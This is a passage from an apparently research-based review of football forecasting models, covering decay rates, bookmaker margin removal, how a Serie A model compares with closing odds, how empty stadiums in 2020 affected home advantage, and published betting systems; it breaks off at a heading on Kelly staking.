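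Pitcan's rate of 0.002 per day is almost the same as the rate Dixon and Coles chose in 1997. Pitcan contrasts it with their figure of 0.0065, which would mean the 1997 model discounted old matches about three times as fast if both rates were per day. However, Boshnakov, Kharrat and McHale (2016), in *A Bivariate Weibull Count Model for Forecasting Association Football Scores*, and Clegg, Song and Cartlidge (2026), in *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*, both state that Dixon and Coles measured time in half-weeks. Dividing 0.0065 by 3.5 gives 0.0019 per day.

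Half-lives are easier to compare. A half-life is the time it takes for a match to lose half its weight. *The Probabilistic Final Standing Calculator* (2021) uses a half-life of 390 days, which Ley and colleagues had found worked best over ten Premier League seasons.

| Study | Rate as published | Rate per day | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Coles | 0.0065 per half-week | 0.0019 | 373 days |
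| Pitcan | 0.002 per day | 0.0020 | 347 days |
| Ley and colleagues | half-life of 390 days | 0.0018 | 390 days |
| Boshnakov and colleagues | 0.002 per half-week | 0.0006 | 1,213 days |

Three of the four studies, covering two countries and different decades, arrived at a half-life of about a year. Boshnakov and colleagues published the same number for the decay rate as Pitcan, but theirs is per half-week, which gives a half-life of more than three years. Their data hardly favoured that choice, since varying the rate from 0 to 0.008 changed their measure of forecast quality by only about one unit on a total of around 316.

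The unit matters to anyone copying the rate into a new program. At 0.002 per day, the weights of all of a team's past league matches add up to about 52 matches at full weight. At 0.0065 per day, they would add up to 16, and the ratings would depend much more on luck in recent games. Berrar and colleagues' best window in the 2023 challenge was 40 matches, which also suggests that ratings should draw on many past matches.

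### Removing the bookmaker's margin

Pitcan converted the closing odds into probabilities with a method based on the work of the economist Hyun Song Shin. The simpler proportional method assumes that a bettor loses the same percentage on every outcome. In practice, bets on outsiders usually lose a larger percentage than bets on favourites, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias, so it tends to overestimate outsiders' chances.

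Shin explained the bias by supposing that a share z of the money comes from insiders who already know the result. An insider who backs a winner at 20 to 1 costs the bookmaker far more than one who backs a winner at even money, so the bookmaker builds more protection into the long odds. If π is the inverse of an outcome's decimal odds and S is the sum of the inverses for the match, the outcome's probability is

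p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)π²/S) − z] / [2(1 − z)]

The computer adjusts z until the probabilities add up to one. For odds of 1.80 on the home team, 3.75 on the draw and 4.75 on the away team, z is 0.016, as if insiders had placed 1.6% of the money.

*Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) compared several such methods on five bookmakers' odds for 90,014 football matches. The power method raises every inverse price to the same power, chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. The paper's own method subtracts more from outcomes whose prices it treats as more uncertain, so that the bookmaker can be equally confident of a profit on each outcome. The table shows the four methods' probabilities for the odds above and their log loss for two of the bookmakers.

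| Method | Home win | Draw | Away win | Log loss, Pinnacle | Log loss, Interwetten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 53.8% | 25.8% | 20.4% | 1.00449 | 1.00575 |
| Shin | 54.3% | 25.6% | 20.1% | 1.00432 | 1.00477 |
| Power | 54.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% | 1.00431 | 1.00455 |
| Equal confidence | 54.7% | 25.5% | 19.8% | 1.00428 | 1.00449 |

The new method did significantly better than the others for most of the bookmakers, though Shin's method and the power method beat it for Bet365. With so many matches, a difference can be statistically significant but have no practical importance. For Pinnacle, the best and worst methods differ by 0.0002.

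Goto and colleagues also tested Shin's explanation that insiders cause the margin. If it is right, bookmakers with smaller margins should have fewer insiders and therefore less accurate prices. They found no significant relationship between margin and accuracy. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the test had only about 60 combinations of bookmaker and season. Shin's method can also be useful even if the explanation is wrong. All the methods that adjust for the favourite–longshot bias tended to underestimate draws, which is a more practical problem. Draws usually have long odds, but the bias seems to affect them less than it affects wins by outsiders.

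Neither problem is large enough to change the comparison with Pitcan's model. In a Premier League test by Clegg and colleagues, an RPS difference of 0.009 between a model and the market corresponded to a log loss difference of 0.023. At that ratio, the log loss difference in Serie A would be about 0.017, more than ten times the largest difference between any two margin-removal methods in the table.

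### The result over seven seasons

After choosing the settings on six earlier seasons, Pitcan forecast the 2,660 matches from 2019–20 to 2025–26 two weeks at a time. The model picked the right outcome in 53.4% of matches. Always picking a home win, the most common result, would have been right in about 44%. The model's average RPS was 0.1972, which is worse than the closing price's 0.1905.

The difference of 0.0067 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.0046 to 0.0088, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The closing price also did better in each of the seven seasons, which would have a 1 in 128 chance of happening if the two forecasts were equally good. The test was a backtest, and Pitcan could have designed the model with some knowledge of these seasons. Any such hindsight would have helped the model, so the closing price's better results are more convincing.

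To check whether Pitcan's model lost to the market because it was badly programmed, we can compare it with one that Clegg and colleagues used to forecast 280 Premier League matches from 2024–25. Their model has attack and defence ratings similar to Dixon and Coles's and the same half-life, but it predicts the waiting time until the next goal. Its forecasts before kick-off had an RPS of 0.2102, against 0.2012 for the last prices on Betfair, an exchange where customers bet against each other. This deficit of 0.0090 was a little larger than Pitcan's. The matches were different, but nothing suggests that Pitcan's program was weaker than others of its kind.

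Clegg and colleagues then replaced the ratings their model had learned from past matches with values that reproduced the Betfair prices as closely as possible, and its RPS improved to 0.2008. They did the same with two other published models that describe the flow of goals differently, which scored 0.2011 and 0.2017. Once the models contained the same information about the teams, the choice between them hardly affected the forecasts before kick-off.

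Fischer and Heuer (2024), in *Match predictions in soccer*, reached a similar conclusion with a different approach. They compared neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees) with Poisson models, and found that the choice of model and features had only a minor influence. Their models could use all the other results of the season, including later ones, which would be leakage in a real forecast. They allowed this to measure how good predictions from results could be.

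### What a pooling weight of zero means

A logarithmic pool combines two forecasts by multiplying them together, with an exponent that sets how much each one counts. For each outcome,

pooled probability ∝ (model's probability)^w × (price's probability)^(1 − w)

where ∝ means that the three products are then divided by their sum so that they add up to one. The weight w runs from 0, which ignores the model, to 1, which ignores the price. Suppose the closing odds on the example match were 1.80, 3.75 and 4.75. The model's forecast is 52.0%, 25.7% and 22.3%, and Shin's method gives 54.3%, 25.6% and 20.1% for the price. With w = 0.5, the pooled forecast is 53.1%, 25.7% and 21.2%.

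Pitcan looked for the model weight, w, that gave the lowest log loss on the validation seasons. A positive weight would mean that the model improved on the price in at least some matches, even if it was worse overall. The best weight was 0.000. In both the validation and the test seasons, log loss rose steadily as the model's weight increased from zero.

This is a better test than comparing the two forecasts' accuracy. Two forecasters who each pick 54% of results correctly may have been right about different matches, or they may have made the same picks in every match, in which case combining them gains nothing. The pooling weight can distinguish these cases. Pitcan recommends that researchers report the weight whenever they have odds, and that they compare accuracy with the base rate instead of the one in three expected from guessing.

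Goals may be too rare to measure how well a team played. A team can have ten good chances and still lose 1–0. Pitcan therefore fitted a second version of the model to shots on target, which are more frequent and should depend less on luck.

| Forecasts in the pool | Closing price | Goals model | Shots model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and shots | – | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Price and shots | 1.00 | – | 0.00 |
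| All three | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shots model had a weight of 0.35 when the only alternative was the goals model, so shots on target contain useful information that goals do not. Its weight fell to zero when the alternative was the closing price, because the price already reflected whatever the shots could add.

The result also shows that the method can detect extra information when there is some, and does not automatically give the second forecast a weight of zero. Shots on target are still a crude measure, because a tap-in and a shot from 30 metres count the same. Expected goals, which weight each shot by its chance of going in, might be more informative, but Pitcan did not have the licensed data to test them.

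### Better calibrated, less sharp

The model did worse than the closing price even though its home-win probabilities were at least as well calibrated. Pitcan checked calibration by fitting a curve that relates each forecast's probability of a home win to how often the home team won. The curve has a slope of 1 when forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and the slope was 0.995 for the model and 1.103 for the market. According to the fitted curves, home teams given a 30% chance by the model won about 29% of the time, while those given 30% by the market won about 26% of the time. At 70%, both forecasts were close to correct.

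The market had a better RPS than the model because its forecasts were sharper, meaning that they moved further from the base rates. The base rates had smaller calibration errors than either forecast on home wins and away wins, even though they don't depend on which teams are playing.

The evidence that the model was better calibrated is weak. With 2,660 matches, each slope is uncertain by roughly 0.05. On home wins, the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.021 for the model and 0.029 for the market, but even a perfectly calibrated forecast would show a gap of about 0.02 by chance. The market had the smaller gap on draws and away wins.

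The market's slope also complicates the pooling result a little, because a slope above 1 suggests that the probabilities implied by the prices should have been slightly more extreme. Mixing them with a less sharp model makes them less extreme, so part of the penalty for including the model may have come from its lack of sharpness. The pool's two exponents must add up to one, so it can't sharpen the prices and add a little of the model at the same time. A pool with two free exponents could do both, and might give the model a small positive weight. A large weight would be surprising, given how far the model was behind the market.

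### Using the model for a whole season

A model that adds nothing to the bookmaker's price for a match can still be used to estimate things that have no price. On 1 March 2026, Fiorentina were 16th of 20 teams with twelve matches left, and the bottom three are relegated to the second division. Pitcan used the model to estimate how much each remaining match mattered to Fiorentina. The program simulated the rest of the season 20,000 times and compared the team's chance of avoiding relegation when they won a given match with their chance when they lost it.

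| Match | Survival if they win | Survival if they lose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away to Lecce | 98.7% | 91.4% | 7.3 points |
| Home to Inter | 98.8% | 95.5% | 3.3 points |

Lecce were Fiorentina's rivals in the fight against relegation, so a win there would take points away from a direct competitor as well as adding three for Fiorentina. Inter went on to win the league. Pitcan concluded that resting a tired player would do the least harm in the Inter match. That follows only if the player affects the chance of winning about equally in both matches. The model can't be used to test this because it has no information about players.

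The simulations gave Fiorentina an average of 41.4 points and a 96.4% chance of avoiding relegation. The club finished 15th with 42 points. One club's result in one season can't confirm a probability of 96%, but a result far from the forecast would have been a reason to doubt the simulations.

### Odds as inputs in the 2018 study

The new paper corrects several errors in Pitcan's earlier study of Serie A, published in 2018. One was using bookmakers' odds as inputs to the model and then comparing its forecasts with the same odds. A model can match the bookmaker by copying those odds, so it would appear as good as the market even if it had learned nothing about football.

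In *Dynamic Graph-Based Forecasts of Bookmakers' Odds in Professional Tennis*, Penn, Michael and Bhatt (2025) compared seven models, including their own, with bookmakers' odds. Only the model that had the odds as an input picked more winners than the odds did. Its lead was 0.10 percentage points over 3,996 tennis matches, or about four matches.

Odds can be a good input for other purposes. Penn and colleagues trained a model on the odds of earlier matches to estimate the odds for matches that bookmakers had not yet priced. It picked 1,237 of 1,684 winners at the major championships of 2024 and 2025, compared with 1,249 for the actual odds. The model was nearly as accurate as the bookmakers because it had learned from their odds, so its accuracy is not evidence of independent information.

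The closing price predicted results better than Pitcan's new model did. Because the new model uses no odds, this finding is easier to interpret than the old model's apparent success. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points from the earlier study, despite nine more seasons of data and better methods. That gain could be entirely due to chance, because the standard error of an accuracy measured on 2,660 matches is about one percentage point.

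### A deliberate timing error

People who had not written the code audited its most important parts, including the walk-forward test. As part of this audit, a one-line change moved the boundary between the training matches and the matches to forecast, giving the model results it should not have had. Writing "on or before this date" instead of "before this date" is enough to cause this kind of error.

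| Forecast | RPS |
|---|---|
| Model with the timing error | 0.1849 |
| Closing price | 0.1905 |
| Model without the error | 0.1972 |

The error improved the model's RPS by 0.0123, almost twice its true deficit to the market, and made the model appear to beat the market by 0.0056. A developer who made this mistake by accident would have had a publishable result, with an accuracy far below the 94% that revealed a problem with Huang and Li's baseball model.

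The experiment shows what results this leak would produce, and the reported results do not look like them. It cannot rule out every other mistake. A leak through the inputs would need a separate check, though there are fewer ways for one to occur in a model that uses only dates, teams and goals or shots. The experiment would also not detect an error that made the model worse, and Pitcan acknowledges that a coding mistake can easily produce a negative result.

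The audit found four faults, which Pitcan corrected before calculating the published figures. Two were ineffective automated tests. One was meant to detect leakage but passed even when the program contained a deliberate leak. The other checked only that the probabilities added up to one, which they would do even in a completely wrong forecast. The final software has 126 tests, but these two faults show that having many tests is weak evidence that a program is correct.

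### Team news and other leagues

The closing price reflects information that the model lacked. By kick-off, bettors know the line-ups, and the price has had time to adjust for an injury in training or a goalkeeper with flu. The model used no data on injuries, suspensions, transfers or rest. Some of the 0.0067 difference is therefore due to missing information rather than a poor method, but Pitcan's data cannot show how much.

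Comparing the model with the odds available several days before each match would better separate the two explanations. If the model received a positive weight when pooled with those earlier odds but not with the closing odds, it would contain information that the odds reflected only later. If it received zero weight in both cases, late team news would not explain why the closing price outweighed the model in the pool.

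The result doesn't rule out improving on the price. Pitcan expects any remaining advantage to come from private information, such as a club's own records of players' fitness and training. The same model might also get a positive weight in a smaller league, with fewer bettors and less public information. The study can't test this because all 2,660 test matches come from Serie A, one of Europe's biggest leagues, where a lot of money goes into correcting mistaken odds.

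## Matches without crowds in 2020: when past seasons stop being a guide

The Serie A model in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* gives a year-old match about half the weight of one played today. That works only if football a year ago was much like football now. In March 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic stopped Europe's leagues, and most of those that resumed finished the season in empty stadiums. Models trained on earlier seasons had correctly estimated home advantage, but nobody knew how much of it depended on the crowd. The restart is therefore a rare case of possible drift with a known starting date.

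### How much home advantage fell

In *Estimating the change in soccer's home advantage during the Covid-19 pandemic*, Benz and Lopez (2020) compared 1,699 matches after the restart with 25,158 earlier ones, in 17 leagues from 13 countries. They used a Poisson goal model with attack and defence ratings, much like Dixon and Coles's, and estimated each league's home advantage separately before and after the restart. The table shows some of their estimates, converted into the extra goals a team scores by playing at home.

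| League | Matches after restart | Extra goals before | Extra goals after | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian Bundesliga | 63 | +17% | −18% | 99.9% |
| German Bundesliga | 82 | +27% | −2% | 99.5% |
| Spanish La Liga | 110 | +36% | +16% | 95.9% |
| English Premier League | 92 | +28% | +30% | 41.6% |
| Italian Serie A | 124 | +23% | +34% | 12.5% |
| Swiss Super League | 65 | +20% | +44% | 4.3% |

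Home advantage fell in 11 of the 17 leagues and rose in 6. Some of this variation is luck, because each league's change has a standard error of roughly ten percentage points. If the true change had been the same everywhere, luck would produce a spread this wide only about one time in fifty, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The leagues probably did differ, but by less than the table shows.

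Most other researchers combined data from several leagues. McCarrick and colleagues, who, according to the review *The impact of crowd effects on home advantage of football matches*, compared 4,844 matches from 15 leagues, found that home advantage dropped from 0.29 to 0.15 goals per match. Benz and Lopez estimated that it fell from 0.32 to 0.24 goals in a typical league, a drop about half as large.

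### Crowds, congestion and the long decline

Other things changed besides the crowd. Leagues allowed five substitutes instead of three, players had missed weeks of normal training, and the Bundesliga squeezed its last 82 matches into six weeks. A tight schedule might hurt visitors more, since they also have to travel.

*COVID-19, Home Advantage in Professional Soccer, and Betting Market Efficiency* (Fischer and Haucap, 2021) accounts for fixture congestion in the top two German divisions by controlling for the difference in the two teams' days of rest, along with their league positions, recent results and players' market values. This allows for one team being more tired than the other, but not for any effect of both being tired. Comparing the divisions helps to check for that effect, because both restarted on the same day and each played about 80 matches by the end of the season. The share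 of home wins fell from 44.7% to 32.5% in the Bundesliga but rose from 41.6% to 43.2% in the second division. If congestion were the main cause of the Bundesliga's decline, home wins should have fallen in both divisions.

Fischer and Haucap suggest that home advantage fell more in the Bundesliga than in the lower division because Bundesliga teams were used to bigger crowds. That is plausible, but the changes in the two divisions differ by less than two standard errors, so the difference could also be due to chance.

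The slow decline of home advantage is a separate problem. Pitcan reports that home teams in Serie A won 47.5% of matches from 2007 to 2013 but only 40.2% from 2023 to 2026, while the ratio of home goals to away goals fell from 1.38 to 1.14. Someone who compared home results in the empty stadiums of 2020 with the average of the previous ten seasons would blame the missing crowds for part of a decline that had begun years earlier.

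Wunderlich, Weigelt and colleagues (2021), in *How does spectator presence affect football?*, accounted for the long-term trend in home advantage in two ways, using 1,006 matches without spectators and 36,882 with them from ten leagues. They first compared matches within the 2019–20 season only, too short a period for a long-term trend to matter. The home team's average lead was 0.27 goals with a crowd and 0.23 without, a fall of about one sixth. When they used all ten seasons and included a steady yearly trend in the model, the lead fell by about one third, from 0.33 to 0.22 goals. Neither fall was statistically significant, though the second came close (p = 0.056).

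The estimates differ because home advantage was already unusually low in 2019–20 before the leagues stopped. If that was bad luck for home teams, the larger estimate is better. Betting odds support the bad-luck explanation, since the home advantage they implied was fairly stable until the break and then dropped by a third.

Wunderlich and colleagues also studied 5,624 amateur matches in Germany, which almost nobody watches. Home teams scored 21% more goals than visitors, compared with 18% in the professional matches without crowds. Much of home advantage therefore seems to have causes other than the crowd. The crowd clearly affected refereeing and play. Without spectators, visitors no longer received more yellow cards than home teams, and the home team's lead in shots fell by more than half. None of these comparisons can fully isolate the crowd's effect, because every match without spectators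 took place during the pandemic.

### What happened to the odds

The Bundesliga restarted before the other major leagues, so bookmakers had little evidence about matches without crowds. In *Bookmakers' mispricing of the disappeared home advantage in the German Bundesliga*, Deutscher, Winkelmann and Ötting (2020) studied the 83 matches the league played without spectators that season. Home teams won 32.5% of them, compared with 49.6% in the same closing rounds of the previous five seasons. Bookmakers still made the home team the favourite in about 60% of the matches. Equal bets on every home team would have lost 33.8% of the money staked, while equal bets on every away team would have made 14.7%. Deutscher and colleagues found no sign that the mispricing shrank before the season ended.

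Fischer and Haucap followed matches to the end of the next season. They estimated that the odds overstated the home team's chance of winning by 16.5 percentage points in the first round after the restart, and that the gap disappeared after about 23 rounds. The odds hardly moved during that time, and the gap closed because home teams began to win more often, even though stadiums were still mostly empty.

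A bettor who noticed the pattern in June and kept betting on it would have lost money the following season. At one bookmaker's closing odds, betting on every away team made 16.2% at the end of 2019–20 and lost 15.7% in 2020–21. With £1 on each match, that is a profit of about £13 followed by a loss of about £48. In the second division, the same strategy lost 17.8% even in the first few weeks.

The early profit was weak evidence. In the calculation by Deutscher and colleagues, 37 winning bets paid an average of £2.57 each, so the profit would have become a loss if five of them had lost. Bets on away teams had also made a 5.5% profit earlier that season, when crowds were present. The heavy losses from bets on home teams are harder to explain by luck.

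*Are Betting Markets Inefficient?* (Winkelmann, Ötting and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the earlier Bundesliga study, uses simulations to show how often an efficient market appears inefficient for a while by chance. *Betting Market Inefficiencies in European Football* (2020), which covers 14 seasons of the five biggest leagues, finds barely more inefficient periods than chance would produce.

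Hegarty and Whelan (2022), in *The Wisdom of No Crowds*, judged the odds more favourably after studying 4,338 matches from Germany, Italy, England and Spain, 1,862 of them with few or no spectators. They used Asian handicap bets, in which the weaker team starts with an imaginary lead chosen to make the bet roughly even. The size of that lead reflects the goal difference the market expects.

| Evidence | Home advantage before | Change without crowds |
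|---|---|---|
| Asian handicaps | 0.31 goals | −0.15 goals |
| Match results | 0.26 goals | −0.13 goals |

The handicaps moved by about 0.10 goals within the first 40 matches and changed little after that. The results were much less steady. Bundesliga home teams won only 11 of their first 54 matches, and after 80 to 120 matches across the four leagues, the estimated drop in home advantage was over 0.5 goals. That would have given visitors about as big an advantage as home teams used to have.

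The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. The odds changed immediately, by less than the first Bundesliga results seemed to justify, and then stayed at about the same level. This looked like a serious mistake over a few weeks in one league, but it was about right over more than a year in four leagues.

### The cost of forgetting faster

A statistical model has to learn about such a change from results. Suppose that home advantage drops overnight from 0.30 to 0.15 goals in a league of 20 teams with a steady flow of matches. If the half-life is h days, the share of the total weight on matches from the last t days is

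1 − 2^(−t/h)

With Pitcan's half-life of 347 days, matches played under the new conditions carry only 16% of the weight after 90 days. The model's estimate of home advantage will be about 0.30 − 0.16 × 0.15 = 0.28 goals, still close to the old value of 0.30. With a half-life of 100 days, those matches carry 46% of the weight and the estimate is 0.23.

Faster forgetting leaves less data for each estimate. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted matches that would give the same precision. It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and it falls from about 1,040 matches to 300 for the league and from 104 to 30 for each team. Since a match's goal difference typically differs from its expected value by about 1.65 goals, the errors due to luck are roughly as follows.

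| Half-life | Weight on new conditions after 90 days | Home advantage still overstated by | Luck in home advantage | Luck in one team's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 347 days | 16% | 0.13 goals | 0.05 goals | 0.16 goals |
| 100 days | 46% | 0.08 goals | 0.10 goals | 0.30 goals |

Three months after a large shock, the two kinds of error in home advantage combine to a typical total of 0.14 goals for the slower model and 0.12 for the faster one. The faster model is therefore only slightly more accurate, and its team ratings are nearly twice as noisy, even in ordinary seasons.

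Pitcan's 2018 study of Serie A accidentally put much more weight on recent matches. Its measure of form nominally covered five matches, but the latest match carried 64% of the total weight, and the effective sample size was 2.1 matches.

The matches without crowds also show how drift differs from overfitting. The decision tree that failed on Tottenham's 1996–97 season had learned coincidences from 38 matches, and most of those coincidences would have disappeared with several thousand similar matches. More old data does not help with drift. The 36,882 matches with crowds in the study by Wunderlich and colleagues are enough to measure their average home advantage to within about 0.01 goals, but that average was too high for 2020. Adding older seasons would have made the estimate more precise but moved it further from the 2020 value, because home advantage used to be larger.

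### Time weights, changing parameters and judgement

Time weighting is the simplest remedy, but it usually applies one decay rate to every parameter, so shortening the half-life to keep up with changes in home advantage also makes the team ratings noisier. The rate itself is also chosen using past data. Pitcan chose it on seasons up to 2018–19, when home advantage changed slowly, so the validation data could not show how well the model would perform after a sudden change.

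The model's RPS deficit to the closing price was largest in 2019–20, at 0.0101, compared with 0.0044 to 0.0071 in the next six seasons. Empty stadiums may not explain this, because only about a third of that season's matches came after the restart, and neither Benz and Lopez nor Hegarty and Whelan found a fall in Serie A's home advantage.

Models with changing parameters can let home advantage and team strength change at different rates. A common type, the state-space model, treats each strength as a hidden quantity that shifts a little between matches or seasons, and estimates the typical size of those shifts from the data. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a betting test for AI agents, describes such models as the traditional way to track changing teams.

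Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach to Predict Football Matches with Changed Home Advantage*, tested a model of this kind on four major leagues. Each team's skill started from its value in the previous season, while home advantage could take a new value every season. Using all matches up to the end of 2020–21, they estimated that home advantage had fallen from 0.35 goals before the break to 0.17 after it. To keep the test season's results out of their forecasts, they re-estimated skill and home advantage after the break using only about 400 matches from the end of 2019–20. They then used these estimates as inputs to five machine-learning models to forecast the 1,446 matches of 2020–21. Average accuracy was 50.8%, compared with 50.4% when home advantage was fixed, a gain of about five matches.

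Such a small gain is not surprising. In an even match, a home advantage of 0.18 goals raises the chance of a home win by about four percentage points, which seldom changes the most likely result. If a forecast wrongly moves four points from the away win to the home win, its average RPS gets worse by only 0.0016. An error of that size matters to a bettor, who may be looking for an advantage of a few points, but it barely changes the forecast's accuracy.

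Human judgement can adjust faster than a model trained on results. Anyone setting odds in May 2020 knew that the stadiums would be empty, but the model's data could not reflect this until matches had been played. There was little evidence on how large an adjustment to make. Hegarty and Whelan cite an earlier study of 160 matches played behind closed doors, mostly as punishment for fans' behaviour, which estimated a drop of 0.11 goals with a standard error of 0.15.

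After 120 matches in 2020, the new results pointed to a drop of about 0.5 goals, also with a standard error of about 0.15. Anyone relying on these two estimates alone should have weighted them equally and expected a drop of about 0.3 goals. The handicaps stayed near 0.15, which turned out to be closer. Bookmakers and bettors may have reasoned that visitors still had to travel and play on an unfamiliar pitch, so losing the crowd could not plausibly turn home advantage into a disadvantage. They may also have been lucky. They made a similar adjustment in Serie A, where the results never showed a drop, and kept it there throughout the following season.

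## Betting systems: profits on past seasons and profits from real bets

Betting on away teams in the German Bundesliga made money for a few weeks in 2020 but lost money over the following season. Developers of betting systems usually look for longer-lasting profits by simulating bets on past seasons, and only a few go on to bet real money.

Four systems cover most of the approaches. Benter (2008), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (first published in 1994), describes betting on Hong Kong horse races using a model that combined its own probabilities with the public's. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, bet on football without a forecasting model, choosing bets where one bookmaker's odds were well above the average across bookmakers. In basketball, Hubáček, Šourek and Železný (2019), in *Exploiting sports-betting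 market using machine learning*, trained a model to make predictions that differed from the bookmaker's. Walsh and Joshi (2024) chose between basketball models by their calibration instead of their accuracy.

| System | Sport and period | Bets | Result | Real money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benter | Horse racing, five seasons | about 470 races a year | Profit in four seasons, loss in one | yes |
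| Kaunitz and colleagues, closing odds | Football, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | +3.5% | no |
| Same, odds 1 to 5 hours before the match | September 2015 – February 2016 | 6,994 | +9.9% | no |
| Same, on paper | March – April 2016 | 407 | +5.5% | no |
| Same, with money | April – September 2016 | 265 | +7.2% | yes |
| Hubáček and colleagues | NBA basketball, 2007–2014 | – | Profit | no |
| Walsh and Joshi | NBA basketball, one season | – | +34.7% by calibration, −35.2% by accuracy | no |

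The football returns are profits as a percentage of the money staked.

### Benter: combining a model with the public's odds

In Hong Kong, the bets on a race go into a shared pool. The track keeps a percentage and divides the rest among the winning tickets, so the public's bets set the odds. The track's share averaged about 19% in Benter's time, according to a summary of his paper (cyda, 2020, *Bill Benter (1994) Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*). With a 19% share, if 5% of the money is on a horse, a winning $1 ticket pays 0.81 / 0.05 = $16.20, so a bet on the horse makes money on average only if its real chance of winning is above 6.2%.

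Benter first built a model based on each horse's recent form, past results, jockey, weight and starting position. Some of its features took a lot of work. To measure how well a certain distance suited a horse, Benter predicted the horse's finishing position in each past race from everything except distance, then compared the prediction with its actual position.

The second step combined the model with the public's odds. For each horse,

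combined probability ∝ (model's probability)^a × (public's probability)^b

with a and b estimated from race results. This resembles the pool that Pitcan used for Italian football, except that the exponents do not have to add up to one. Suppose the model gives a horse a 10% chance, the public gives it 5%, and both exponents are 0.5. The combined probability is √(0.10 × 0.05), or about 7%, before rescaling. At odds of 16.20, the model alone promises a return of $1.62 for each dollar, while the combined estimate promises $1.13.

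The lower figure is more believable because the public has information that is missing from the model's data. A stable worker may know that a horse has not eaten its breakfast, and bets by people with such information change the odds. When a model's estimate differs greatly from the public's, the cause is often something left out of the model. Benter later called using the public odds his most important innovation.

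The system made a profit in four of its first five reported seasons and lost about 20% of its starting capital in the other. Someone betting at random would lose about 19% of every stake, so luck is much less likely to produce four winning seasons out of five than it would be if each season were a coin toss. Because the bets were real, the result does not depend on simulated odds. The main reason for caution is selection, since gamblers who built similar systems and lost had little reason to publish a paper. By cyda's account, finding a significant advantage took five years of one person's work, and making the operation highly profitable took five more.

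### Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner: betting on odds that stand out

Kaunitz and colleagues let the bookmakers do the forecasting. They collected odds from up to 32 bookmakers for 479,440 football matches in 818 leagues. The inverse of the average odds, which they called the consensus probability, predicted how often each result occurred almost perfectly after they subtracted a few percentage points for the bookmakers' margin. They placed a bet when

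highest odds > 1 / (consensus probability − 0.05)

Suppose the average odds on a home win are 2.20, which gives a consensus probability of 45.5%. The system bets if any bookmaker offers more than 1 / 0.405 = 2.47. In the data, home teams with this consensus probability win about 42% of the time, so a bet at 2.48 has an expected return of about 4%. A bookmaker might offer such odds to attract customers, or because too many people have bet on the visitors.

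At closing odds, the system returned 3.5% over ten years, while random bets of the same kind, also at the highest odds available, lost 3.3%. The 3.5% return may be slightly too high, because Kaunitz and colleagues chose the 0.05 threshold by trying values from 0.01 to 0.10 on past matches. They then tested the system on matches played after the backtest period, using their own record of how the odds changed before kick-off, and it returned 9.9%.

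They then checked by hand whether the odds were still on offer, first betting on paper and later staking $50 at a time. The real bets made $957.50. The paper gives this as a return of 8.5%, but on 265 bets of $50 it is 7.2%. The higher figure could be right if bookmakers' limits reduced some of the stakes, although the paper's combined return of 6.2% for paper and real bets is based on $50 stakes throughout.

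Those 265 bets are weak evidence by themselves. At odds of about 2.3, their return has a standard error of roughly seven percentage points, so the profit was only about one standard error above zero. Random betting would have matched the combined profit on the 672 paper and real bets about one time in eleven (p = 0.089). Kaunitz and colleagues replied that they had expected this, because in their simulations the system's advantage over random betting became clear only as the number of bets grew. This is reasonable, but it means the strong evidence comes from the simulations.

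### Why a more accurate model can lose money

Hubáček and colleagues trained a model to make predictions that differ from the bookmaker's after finding how hard it is to make better ones. Hubáček (2024), in *Sport prediction market modeling with portfolio optimization*, compared nine football models and found that their predictions were very similar. A new model with better features outperformed all nine but was still much less accurate than the bookmakers.

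A bettor does not need to be more accurate than the bookmaker overall, because the bookmaker has to offer a price on every game and the bettor can choose which ones to bet on. What matters is being on the right side of the price. Suppose the home team in a basketball game has a 60% chance of winning, and the odds are 1.75 for the home team and 2.15 for the visitors. Two models make these forecasts:

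| Model | Home win | Error | Bet | Expected by the model | Real average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53% | 7 points | Visitors | +1% | −14% |
| B | 75% | 15 points | Home team | +31% | +5% |

Model A's probabilities are closer to the truth, and it has the better Brier score and log loss. But it bets on the visitors, because its probability for them times the odds gives an expected return above the stake (0.47 × 2.15 = 1.01), and it loses 14% on average. Model B is badly overconfident but bets on the right team. Both models pick the home team as the more likely winner, so their accuracy is the same.

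How often a bettor picks the winner is a poor guide to profit. A bettor who is right 70% of the time at average odds of 1.40 gets back 98p for every £1 staked, while one who is right 40% of the time at odds of 2.75 gets back £1.10. In *Wages of wins*, Zimmermann (2017) found that high accuracy did not guarantee a high payout in college basketball, the NBA and American football, because different models correctly predicted different kinds of games.

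Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, therefore recommend a training objective that rewards disagreement with the market as well as accuracy. A simple version would minimise

(forecast − result)² − c × (forecast − bookmaker's probability)²

where c sets how much the model gains by disagreeing. If c is zero, this is ordinary training. As c rises, the model has less reason to repeat what the odds already show, and more reason to use features that the bookmaker may have undervalued. If c is too high, the model disagrees for no good reason.

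Hubáček gives an extreme example of the bettor's advantage. If the true probability, the bookmaker's price and the bettor's forecast are three independent random numbers, and the bookmaker charges no margin, the bettor bets on the underpriced side two times out of three. But the price in this example contains no information about the game. If prices are well calibrated and the model adds no information to them, no rule for choosing bets will profit on average, and the margin will make the average result a loss. A model less accurate than the prices can make money only if it has information they lack or can exploit a bias in them. The Serie A model that got a pooling weight of zero had no detectable information beyond the prices.

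The NBA model had detailed statistics on individual players, which may have given it extra information. Its simulated bets made a cumulative profit over the test seasons, so real bets at the recorded odds would also have made a profit if a bookmaker had accepted them.

### The Kelly stake

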